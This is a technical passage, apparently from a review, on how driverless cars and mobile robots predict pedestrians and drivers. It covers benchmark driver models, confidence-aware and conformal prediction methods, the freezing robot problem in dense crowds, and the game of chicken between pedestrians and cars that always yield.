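The researchers used recordings from a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which an undistracted driver avoided a collision by braking. They removed the driver's braking from each reconstruction, kept the car at a constant speed and used each model to control the braking. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

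| | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Typical difference from the human driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The threshold model crashed when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. A human driver can respond faster to a more urgent threat, but this model always waits for the same distance and then takes the same time to react. The fuzzy safety model, by contrast, responds to small sideways movements that may mean nothing, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

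These errors affect which systems pass. If a driverless car crashed in one of the three cut-ins where the threshold model failed to avoid a crash, a regulator using that model would class the crash as unpreventable, even though a real driver had avoided one there. A regulator using the fuzzy safety model might blame a car for a crash that no human could have avoided, because the model had started braking several seconds earlier in response to a slight drift. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement, including some measure of urgency.

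Selecting near-crashes probably makes the human drivers look better than they are. By definition, the driver in a near-crash avoided a collision, so no model could have a better crash record than the humans in this sample. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing the models on real crashes as well. People who needed to brake suddenly also may not be the right standard of carefulness. A more careful driver might have eased off at the first sign of drift, as the fuzzy safety model does, and never appeared in the data. The evidence against the threshold model is therefore stronger than the evidence that the fuzzy safety model is too cautious.

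Models of drivers from the research literature can do much worse. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) took a type of model that driverless cars use to anticipate other drivers and trained it separately on each of 3,279 real lane changes. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of these situations when it was placed back in them.

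Regulation 157 uses its two benchmark drivers for three highway situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle moves aside to reveal a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. Neither benchmark driver would therefore help with the child at the kerb.

### Simulated pedestrians as a test

Developers can test a car's assumptions about pedestrians in simulation without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave.

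Training the simulated pedestrian to create dangerous situations makes the test harder. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) rewarded a pedestrian whenever it came closer to a car than the RSS distance allowed. By trial and error, the pedestrian could learn which sequences of speeds exposed weaknesses in the car's collision-avoidance software. This should find dangerous cases sooner than random testing. But the pedestrian could choose any speed up to 10 meters per second at every step, close to an Olympic sprinter's pace, so some of the failures it finds may involve behavior that no reasonable bound would cover.

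In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) aimed for ordinary behavior instead. Their simulated pedestrian judges the distance of approaching cars imperfectly, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to change its movement. It can stop, walk, run or step back. The researchers rewarded it for crossing quickly and penalized it for collisions and near misses.

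The model learned, without specific instructions, to hesitate at the kerb, to accept smaller gaps after a long wait and to turn back after stepping out. The odds that it hesitated rose almost twelvefold with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic, and the odds that it abandoned a crossing nearly tripled. These trends are in the same direction as those found in real pedestrians, though the researchers did not calibrate the model to a large set of human data.

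Wang, Ebel and colleagues argue that simulators with scripted pedestrians may understate risk, because a car tested in them never encounters pedestrians who hesitate or step back. A car that plans to pass close behind someone, for example, relies on that person to keep walking. The model's pedestrian steps back at 2 meters per second, so it could move a meter toward the car's path in the half second before the brakes engage.

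The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by running a driverless car with both kinds of pedestrian. It does compare how well the pedestrians avoid being hit in simulated traffic, where CARLA's standard pedestrian was hit in 23.3% of its crossings and the new one in 7.5%. A scripted pedestrian can therefore produce more collisions than a realistic one and still leave out the behavior that a particular car would handle badly, so the number of collisions in a simulator is a poor guide to how demanding the test was.

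The new pedestrian also resembles an adult in most respects. Its eyes are 1.6 meters above the ground, it uses only marked crosswalks, and the model does not represent in detail how parked vehicles block the view. The researchers leave differences in age and attention to future work, so developers who want to test how a car responds to a four-year-old between two parked cars will need another model.

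## Predicting people and noticing when the prediction fails

A car or robot that assumes only a maximum speed for people treats everyone beside the road alike, whether they are hurrying to a bus or looking for a gap in the traffic. By watching how a particular person moves, it can estimate where they are going and leave less room on the side they are unlikely to move toward, though it may leave too little if the estimate is wrong.

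### Inferring a goal from one step

Suppose a woman is walking along a sidewalk with the road on her left. A driverless car's software lists two places she might be going: a bus stop 10 meters ahead of her and a shop door 10 meters to her right. For simplicity, she moves 1 meter at a time, ahead, back, left or right.

The *noisily rational* model, which has roots in economics and cognitive science, assumes that people usually do what serves their goals, but not always. The probability of an action u grows exponentially with its value Q(u) to the person:

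P(u) = e^(β·Q(u)) / Σ e^(β·Q(u′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions open to them. The parameter β sets how strongly value governs the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this to someone who wants to walk the shortest way. The value of a step is then the sum of its length and the distance left afterwards, with a minus sign. If the woman is going to the bus stop, a step ahead has a value of −(1 + 9) = −10. A step to either side is worth −11.05, because it leaves her slightly more than 10 meters away, and a step back is worth −12. The table shows the resulting probabilities for β = 1.

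| Step | If she is going to the bus stop | If she is going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 54.5% | 19.1% |
| Right | 19.1% | 54.5% |
| Left, toward the road | 19.1% | 7.4% |
| Back | 7.4% | 19.1% |

At first the car treats both goals as equally likely. Then she steps ahead. Bayes' rule weights each goal by how probable it made that step:

P(bus stop) = (0.5 × 0.545) / (0.5 × 0.545 + 0.5 × 0.191) = 0.74.

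One step has raised the probability that the bus stop is the destination from 50% to 74%. The same step would have raised it to only 51% with β = 0.05, and to 99.997% with β = 10. The car's prediction therefore depends as much on the choice of β as on what the car observes.

### A goal the model does not contain

Now suppose she has seen an ice cream van across the road, which is not on the car's list of goals, and her first step is to the left. This step is unlikely under either listed goal, but less unlikely if she is going to the bus stop than if she is going to the shop. With β fixed at 10, the car's estimate of the probability that she is going to the bus stop rises to 99.99%, and the car puts the chance that her next step is also toward the road at about one in 90,000. More steps to the left don't correct the error, because Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list.

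Under the model, a person like this looks irrational. Fisac and colleagues call β *model confidence* and let the robot estimate it from what the person does. They read a low β as a sign that the model does not fit the person, though other researchers have often read it as a sign of irrationality.

In the example, the car could start by treating β = 10 and β = 0.05 as equally likely. After she takes a single step to the left, the odds favor β = 0.05 by about 18,000 to 1, and the car predicts that she is almost equally likely to step in any of the four directions next. Confidence returns more slowly. If she had instead taken two steps straight toward the bus stop, the odds would favor β = 10 by less than 8 to 1.

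### Planning with changing confidence

Fisac and colleagues built this into the software of a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that flies across a room where someone is walking. The software repeats four steps:

1. It compares the person's latest movement with the model and updates the probabilities of about ten values of β. Between updates it moves these probabilities slightly back toward their starting point, so that old evidence fades.
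2. It calculates where the person may be at each future moment, averaging over the values of β. If the high values are likely, the forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal. If the low values are likely, it spreads out in all directions.
3. It builds a flight path point by point, and rejects any point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. The calculation includes a margin for the farthest that the quadcopter could stray from its plan.
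4. It follows the path while it calculates a new one.

The 1% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. If a path had ten moments with an independent risk of 1% each, the total risk would be almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues argue that the risks are not independent, because people move continuously, and that the quadcopter can change its plan before a risk becomes serious. They acknowledge that their estimate tends to understate the risk.

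To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the method with two versions that kept β fixed, at 0.05 and at 10. All three versions did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal that the model included. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the quadcopter did not know about, the adaptive version generally stayed farther from them and arrived sooner.

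In the test of an unmodeled goal, each person walked to two goals that were in the model and then back to the start, which was not. The adaptive version was several seconds faster than the other two, but all three came about equally close to the person. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting β saves time when someone's goal is missing from the model, while the evidence that it makes people safer comes from the coffee spill.

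The method also assumes that people ignore the robot, which is more plausible for a slow, light quadcopter than for a car. It detects a wrong model only after the person has moved. A woman walking at 1.4 meters per second needs 0.7 seconds for her first 1-meter step toward the ice cream van. A car at 30 km/h covers 6 meters in that time and then needs another 10 meters to stop. The car's confidence in a forecast that the child at the kerb will wait also rises the longer the child stands still.

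### Forward and backward reachable sets

A planner can guard against everything a person is able to do, without weighing how likely each action is. There are two ways to calculate what this requires.

The reachable sets mentioned earlier are *forward* reachable sets, which cover everywhere the person could get to. In five seconds, someone who walks at up to 1 meter per second could be anywhere within 5 meters of where they are now, so the robot must plan to be outside that circle. This is too cautious because the person will be at only one place in the circle, and the robot will see them going there and can react.

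Software computes a *backward reachable set* by working back in time from a collision. The set contains the robot's inevitable collision states, assuming the person makes the most harmful move at every moment. For each combined state x of robot and person, the software calculates V(x), the smallest clearance that would occur if the robot responded as well as possible to those moves. The set contains every state where V(x) is zero or less. If the robot in the example can move at 2 meters per second and change direction instantly, it can always get away from the walker in open space. It may then come very close, because the set contains only states in which they are already touching.

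Cars cannot dodge like this, so their backward sets are much larger. The sets are also too cautious, because they are computed as if every other driver were a pursuer. A car waiting to merge into a roundabout has to allow for an approaching driver who speeds up and steers into it.

### Drivers who respond to the car

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps the backward set but shortens the list of actions it guards against. It models an encounter between two cars as a game in which the human driver is either a leader or a follower. A follower plans around the robot car's actions, for example by slowing to let it in. A leader chooses a course expecting the robot car to make room.

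The software estimates the driver's role and β together. It then discards actions that are very improbable under the model and calculates the backward set for the remaining range of steering and acceleration. If the driver fits neither role, the likely values of β fall, almost no actions are improbable enough to discard, and the set grows back to nearly its full size. A safety monitor takes over from the planning software whenever the other car reaches the edge of the set.

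The table shows the paper's override rate, which is how often the monitor took over in simulation. Each figure is an average over 20 encounters.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adaptive set | Highway, full set | Highway, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imprecisely | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

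None of these tests produced a collision. When the driver at the roundabout followed the model, the robot car scored 27.75% higher on its own measure of good driving. With the distracted driver, the monitor was almost as cautious as the worst-case version, as intended.

Tian and colleagues then removed each half of the method in turn. Without the estimate of β, the software relied entirely on the game model, and the collision rate with distracted drivers at the roundabout was 25%. Without the game model, there were no collisions, but the monitor took over about as often as with the full set. This version modeled drivers as ignoring the robot car, so it treated a driver who made room as irrational, and its confidence stayed low just when the other driver was being helpful.

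They also replayed 200 encounters between real drivers. The adaptive set classified fewer encounters as unsafe than the full set did, but the drivers still regularly entered states the adaptive set would have forbidden.

### Widening a neural network's forecast

The game model describes drivers using a few goals, such as comfort and progress. Many driverless cars instead use neural networks that learn from recorded traffic, and these can assign high confidence to wrong predictions about rare events. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the confidence parameter β to one such network, Trajectron++. The network predicts a most likely value for a driver's steering and acceleration, with a spread around it. When the driver does something improbable, β falls from 1 toward its minimum of 0.03 and the spread grows. At the minimum,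 the spread is almost six times its original width.

Each change in β requires computing a new forward reachable set, which is normally too slow to do while driving. Nakamura and Bansal trained a second neural network beforehand on a family of these sets. On the road, checking the set that matches the current β for a possible collision takes about 4 milliseconds.

The tests used two scenes from a public collection of traffic recordings, with the robot car approaching an intersection at 76 km/h. In the first, another driver made a U-turn from the far right lane. With the confidence estimate, the robot car detected the danger 52 meters before the stop line and stopped by braking at 4.2 meters per second squared. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 meters and crashed despite braking at 10 meters per second squared.

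In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The network had predicted that the driver's car would stay still, like the cars around it. The robot car detected the danger at 48 meters with the confidence estimate. Without the estimate, it detected the danger at 6 meters and crashed again.

These are large differences, but Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because they expected the network to do badly, and they tuned the lowest value of β by hand until both ended safely. The sets also cover less than the term "safety assurance" suggests. At each moment they allow only for the middle 7.5% of the predicted steering and acceleration values, a share the researchers picked to make the sets resemble earlier ones. A driver can therefore do something quite likely under the network's predictions and still leave the set.

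### Turning past errors into a bound

*Conformal prediction* offers a more exact promise and needs no theory of what people want. It uses a record of how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose that a robot has forecast people's positions in 99 past encounters, and engineers have ranked the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They want a distance that the next error will stay within at least 90% of the time. The method picks the error at place

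k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where n is the number of past encounters and α is the accepted chance of failure. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error was 60 centimeters, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 60 centimeters around the next forecast position and stays clear of it.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the short proof. If the next encounter is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. The proof works for any forecasting method, though a bad one produces a larger circle.

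Even when its assumption holds, the guarantee covers encounters only on average. If 5% of the people in the record are small children, the circle could be too small for every one of them and still meet the 90% target. A stricter target also needs far more data. To limit failures to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 past encounters, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any on record.

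Planning several moments ahead weakens the guarantee further. Huang and colleagues accept a 5% chance of failure at each of five future moments, so they can guarantee only a 75% chance that a person stays within all five circles. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that a robot with a 99% safety target fell slightly short because a neural network estimated the required margin imperfectly.

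### When people start to move differently

The assumption that the next encounter resembles the earlier ones fails if a crowd changes. *Adaptive* conformal prediction therefore adjusts the circle after each forecast. In a simple version with a 10% target, each miss enlarges the radius by nine units and each success shrinks it by one. The radius can settle only if about one forecast in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate is close to 10% however people behave, although the rate in any particular minute can be much higher or lower.

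*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) tested a simulated robot among streams of people who crossed its route at about 1.8 meters per second, much faster than those in its training. The circles were supposed to contain 90% of people's next positions. They contained 88% after 2.5 seconds, 52% after 10 seconds and 91% after 20 seconds. The formal guarantee did not apply because the software capped the size of the circles, but coverage was still worst in the middle of the encounter, when the robot most needed it.

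Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where forecasts tend to be wrong. Coverage after 10 seconds rose to 74%, and the ellipses took up 60% less area on average. The robot still collided with someone in 21% of its runs through the crossing streams, compared with 2% in crowds like those it had trained on.

A radius that grows without a cap causes the opposite problem. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary adaptive circles sometimes became infinitely large when the crowd changed. A robot that used them reached its goal in 20% of runs among eight simulated pedestrians. The robot reached its goal in every run when it used a steadier rule for adjusting the radius and a planner that checks each route afterwards instead of forbidding the circles outright. However, its collision rate in that test was 20%, compared with 10%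 for the first robot.

Guo and colleagues are unusually open about the scope of their guarantee, which limits how often the robot comes too close to someone over a long run. The limit is the sum of the chosen failure rate, a term that shrinks with time, and the share of moments when the robot had lost track of someone or could find no action that passed its safety check. In a crowd where such moments are common, the limit is too high to give much assurance of safety.

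### When the machine changes how people move

The robot can also make the record out of date. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a car that keeps 2 meters away from them, and find that its forecasts of where they will walk are accurate to within half a meter. They then let the car pass closer. Some pedestrians now jump back or hurry, which the old errors do not reflect. The engineers can collect new errors and calculate a new radius, but using it changes how the car drives, which again changes how pedestrians behave.

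The effect can be mild. Huang and colleagues simulated a robot among ten people and calibrated its circles on crowds without a robot. People still stayed within the circles 85% of the time, above the guaranteed 75%. The figure rose to 93% when the robot simulated how people would react to each of its plans and recalculated the circles. But the same program controlled the people in both the robot's simulations and the test, so the robot had a perfect model of how people react.

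*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) reports a much larger effect. In its simulations, three vehicles all used conformal prediction to avoid each other, with a target of at most 10% of positions falling outside the predicted regions. After a single calibration, 40.4% fell outside. Repeating the calibration four times, and retraining the forecasting software each time, reduced this to 7.1%. The share of runs in which the vehicles reached their goals without a collision rose from 88.5% to 97%.

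The error can also make the machine too cautious. Binny and Dixit simulated two vehicles, only one of which used conformal prediction. After a single calibration, that vehicle missed just 0.3% of positions, far below the 15% allowed, and the two vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Repeating the calibration does not fully solve the problem. In the three-vehicle test, a version that recalibrated without retraining seemed to settle after four rounds, but its regions began to change again in later rounds.

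The most rigorous answer so far comes from Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, who call the circular dependence a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Their method protects people during every round of recalibration, whereas simple repetition gives no guarantee until the process settles. It starts with a radius r large enough to be safe. After a round of driving, it calculates the radius q that the new errors would justify. If q is smaller, the method moves only part of the way toward it:

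r_next = (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ).

κ combines how much the car's plan changes when the radius changes with how much people's movements change when the plan does. If r is 2 meters, q is 0.8 meters and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 meters. The 40 centimeters added to q cover the most that people's movements could change in response to the new plan.

The test used a simulated car and pedestrian, with a 90% target. The pedestrian moved away when the car came near, a reaction deliberately left out of the forecast. The new method settled at a radius of about 0.78 meters and met its target. A single calibration, made without the car's influence, gave a radius of about 0.54 meters, and the pedestrian almost never stayed within it. Recalibrating each round without the extra margin also failed almost completely in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilized.

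In a second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others, and none of the methods led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' training, which taught them to avoid collisions among similar machines, so a change in one quadcopter's plan had little effect on them. An ordinary bound therefore fails worse when others react more strongly.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to controllers that respond to events during a run, whereas the original method sets the car's whole plan in advance.

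All of these studies of machine-caused change used simulated people or vehicles. The guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues holds only if there is a known limit on how strongly people react and a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in where people go. The second assumption is reasonable for someone who edges away from a passing car, but it can fail when someone is deciding whether to cross. If the car arrives half a second later, a child who would have stayed at the kerb may run into the road because the gap in front of the car now looks just long enough.

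## When caution stops the robot, and what counting on cooperation changes

People's reactions to a robot can make its predictions wrong, but they can also clear a path for it. A crowd with no gap wide enough for a robot may part as the robot approaches, as it would for a person. A planner that doesn't account for this can stop the robot even when people would have let it through.

### Why perfect forecasts do not help

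A robot whose planner finds no safe path may stop or make needless and sometimes dangerous evasive moves. Trautman and Krause explained this failure, the *freezing robot problem*, in 2010. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument.

Many researchers had blamed the robot's stopping on uncertainty about where people would go. If the software has only people's current positions and speeds, the area each person might occupy soon grows until every route is blocked. The usual remedies were to forecast each person's movements more accurately, or to plan as if the forecasts were accurate and correct the plan at every step. These remedies work well in a sparse crowd.

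Trautman shows why planning around people's predicted paths fails in a dense crowd. Suppose a robot 60 centimeters wide meets two people walking side by side toward it in a corridor 2.5 meters wide. Each person is 50 centimeters wide, with 50 centimeters between them and 50 centimeters between each person and the nearest wall. Even with a perfect forecast that both will walk straight on, the planner finds no gap wide enough, and the robot has to stop.

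In the general proof, each path the robot could take has a penalty that includes its length and any collisions. The floor area is fixed and every extra person's path takes up some of it, so the penalty for the best remaining path rises without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertainty enlarges the area each person's path might occupy, which can only raise the penalty. Better forecasts therefore let the robot enter somewhat denser crowds before it freezes, but they can't prevent freezing altogether.

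The forecast in the example is perfect only if there is no robot in the corridor. The two people would probably see the robot and each step a little to the side. Trautman shows recorded tracks of pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder who spread apart for someone coming the other way. A planner that forecasts each person separately doesn't account for how people react to the robot, so it has to find a path that doesn't require anyone to move aside. In one test, such a planner sent the robot far out of people's way and into a wall, while the people nearby were walking between one another.

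### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

One of the two ways Trautman considers to include people's reactions is to predict how they will respond to whatever path the robot chooses. He rejects this because it assumes that everyone will give way, as if the robot controlled the crowd, and would produce an "obnoxious robot" that might also be dangerous.

His own method, *interacting Gaussian processes*, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path at once. A *Gaussian process* assigns probabilities to all the smooth paths that one person might take, given how they have moved so far and where they are probably going. The robot has one too, which includes its destination. An interaction term, ψ, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two of them close together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human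 Crowds*, write the joint probability as

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) · … · p(f_n | z).

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, z stands for the observations so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term ψ multiplies together one factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α·e^(−d/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, α sets the strength of the effect and h its range. If α is 1 and 2h² is half a meter, the factor is 0.18 at a distance of 10 centimeters, 0.86 at 1 meter and 0.98 at 2 meters.

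If the two people in the corridor each move 25 centimeters toward the wall, the robot can pass between them with 20 centimeters to spare on either side. If people's sideways movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 centimeters, one person is 71% as likely to step aside this far as to walk straight on, and both stepping aside is half as likely as both walking straight on. But if the robot drives between them when they don't move aside, it touches both for several moments in a row, and the penalty from ψ is much larger than that halving. The most probable combination that gets the robot through is therefore the one where both people step aside.

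The robot takes the first step of the most probable combination, observes the result and recalculates. It may therefore drive toward a gap that does not exist yet. If one of the people is reading a phone and keeps walking, each new observation makes it more probable that the person will continue straight, until the robot's best plan is to go around. Trautman reports that the robot did this in his experiments.

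### Lunchtime in the Caltech cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the method in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 meters of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among five to thirty customers getting lunch. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planners received only the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. If the robot came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, a nearby operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

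The experiment compared five ways of driving the robot, in 488 runs over about three months. The basic version of the new method assumed that each person had one known destination. A fuller version allowed for several destinations and uncertain arrival times. The noncooperative planner used the same detailed forecasts of each person as the fuller version, but without the interaction term. The reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe. In the fifth, six people took turns steering the robot by remote control.

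The table gives the share of unsafe runs. The last column, recalculated from the published counts, estimates the share if each planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the noncooperative planner.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting, basic | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Interacting, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

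The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the fuller cooperative planner. Part of that difference arose because the noncooperative planner ran in denser crowds. At equal densities it was unsafe about twice as often, though this correction is rough because some density bands contain only two or three runs. Cooperation still mattered more than detailed forecasts, because the basic cooperative planner was safer than the noncooperative one even though it predicted individuals less well. The noncooperative planner tended to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough.

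The reactive planner had no unsafe runs, but it could not get through a crowd denser than 0.55 people per square meter. It stopped and waited until the crowd thinned. On the study's scale, 1 person per square meter means people standing shoulder to shoulder.

Trautman and colleagues conclude that the fuller method performs comparably with human operators at densities near 1 person per square meter. The two were comparable in crossing time at most densities, but not in safety. The human operators never needed an emergency stop, while all five of the method's runs in the two densest bands were unsafe. Above 0.8 people per square meter, every automatic planner failed consistently, and the operators found the robot extremely difficult to steer.

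The results also depend on people noticing the robot. The first version, with a camera at a height of 3 feet, was almost invisible to customers in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square meter. The researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. They acknowledge that the operator walking nearby probably also influenced the crowd. People might cooperate much less with a small robot on its own.

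### Avoiding a freeze without assuming cooperation

A robot can also try to stay out of places where it might freeze. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, do this in three steps:

1. The software identifies pedestrians who are getting closer to the robot.
2. It predicts where they will be a moment later and draws a boundary around those positions. The area inside is the *potential freezing zone*.
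3. If the robot is about to enter the zone and come too close to someone, it turns by the smallest angle that either avoids the zone or takes it behind the nearest pedestrian.

In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. Frozone never froze, whereas three earlier methods froze in every run when the pedestrian started 3 meters away and in 81% to 100% of runs when the pedestrian started 4 meters away. Frozone did less well in a corridor with 15 pedestrians, where the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60% of runs, compared with 40% for the best of the other methods.

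Frozone depends less on people's cooperation than Trautman's method does, but it still relies on them to keep walking when it passes behind them. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation. Above 1 person per square meter, their system hands control to a neural network trained by trial and error. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) had used such a network in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* because it can learn to coordinate with people without an explicit formula. They also point out that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to find its position, so a frozen robot may also be lost.

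*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a paper on guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge. Recent demonstrations are encouraging, though small. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), the robot follows a person who is going its way and switches to another when that person slows down. It traveled along a crowded 150-meter campus corridor, with more than 40 encounters, and got through a narrow gate without a deadlock. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) crossed a busy science museum 20 times, often with around ten people nearby, without a collision or a freeze. However, it moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

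*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports a 95% success rate on long routes through an office environment, compared with 33% to 75% for three earlier methods. Its robot also navigated an outdoor gym where people often blocked its path. But *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many dense-crowd demonstrations do not report controlled crowd densities, so it is unclear whether the methods would work in denser crowds than those used in development.

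Simulated people can make a robot look safer than it is. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, report that one version of interacting Gaussian processes had no collisions in a simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians. They blame simulated people who yield too easily. The recordings may make a robot look less safe than it is, because recorded people can't react to it. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses simulated people who avoid one another but ignore the robot, so that the robot can't succeed by pushing through. That test has 20 people in 144 square meters, much sparser than a busy cafeteria.

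### A car that always yields

The cafeteria robot depended on people to make room. The reverse problem arises when people know that a machine will always make room for them. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how bad each outcome might be for a car and a pedestrian, measured in seconds of delay. Giving way takes 5 seconds, and each side would accept a delay of 5 million seconds, about two months, to avoid a collision.

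| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | Car loses 5, pedestrian loses 5 | Car loses 5, pedestrian loses 0 |
| Car keeps going | Car loses 0, pedestrian loses 5 | Each loses 5,000,000 |

If the car keeps going with probability p, a pedestrian who steps out loses 5,000,000·p seconds on average, while one who waits loses 5. Stepping out is therefore worthwhile only if p is below one in a million. A human driver may be drunk or distracted, so most pedestrians wait. If the pedestrian knows the car will always yield, p is zero and they lose nothing by stepping out.

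Millard-Ball expects people to cross in front of driverless cars "with impunity" wherever the cars have room to brake. The cars would then be slow in dense city centers. Cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they might give more streets over to pedestrians. Slow traffic delays passengers but is not necessarily a safety failure. Millard-Ball imagines children playing basketball on residential streets, and a child at the kerb would be safer there than on most streets today.

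Fox and colleagues proposed a way for the car to keep moving, called *Sequential Chicken*. As the car and the pedestrian approach each other, each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the car always poses a small threat. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a real vehicle limited to 0.2 meters per second. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps to slow themselves by a similar proportion. A passenger could cut the motors at any moment.

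The researchers recorded 572 moments of conflict, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of them. Pedestrians yielded more as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. However, the model fitted best when it treated a collision as being only as bad for them as a 3-second delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds in real traffic. The volunteers knew that the vehicle was slow and that the passenger could stop it. All three emergency stops happened because a volunteer was testing the passenger, which is how Millard-Ball expects people to treat a car that is sure to stop.

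Soni and Fox suggest that the low figure may partly reflect discomfort at a near miss. If so, a car might deter people by intruding on their personal space, without any real risk of collision. But either threat works only on someone who notices and understands it. A three-year-old, or an adult looking at a phone, may step out anyway, and a car that sometimes doesn't yield could hit them.

### Do people take advantage?

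The evidence so far is mixed on whether pedestrians exploit driverless cars. Soni and Fox, citing a video analysis by Madigan and colleagues, write that people quickly learn to push in front of a robot that stops for every obstacle. But in the laboratory experiment in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), when an automated car yielded, more than 90% of participants waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped before they started to cross in front of it.

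News reports suggest that pedestrians have good reason to wait. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist in San Francisco recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that kept going when he tried to cross, many of them at a marked crosswalk. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that have become less deferential and will now, for example, cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

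None of this refutes Millard-Ball's argument, which applies only to cars that people know will yield. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are driverless. A company can keep its cars moving by making them yield less, but that leaves pedestrians worse off.

### Planning through influence on people

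A car can also plan to change what other people do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, start from the observation that human drivers respond to a driverless car whether or not its planner takes this into account. Their car chooses the actions u_R that maximize

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)),

where x is the present situation and R_R measures how well the outcome serves the car. The term u_H* is the human driver's predicted reply, meaning the actions that would serve the driver best once the car has chosen its own.

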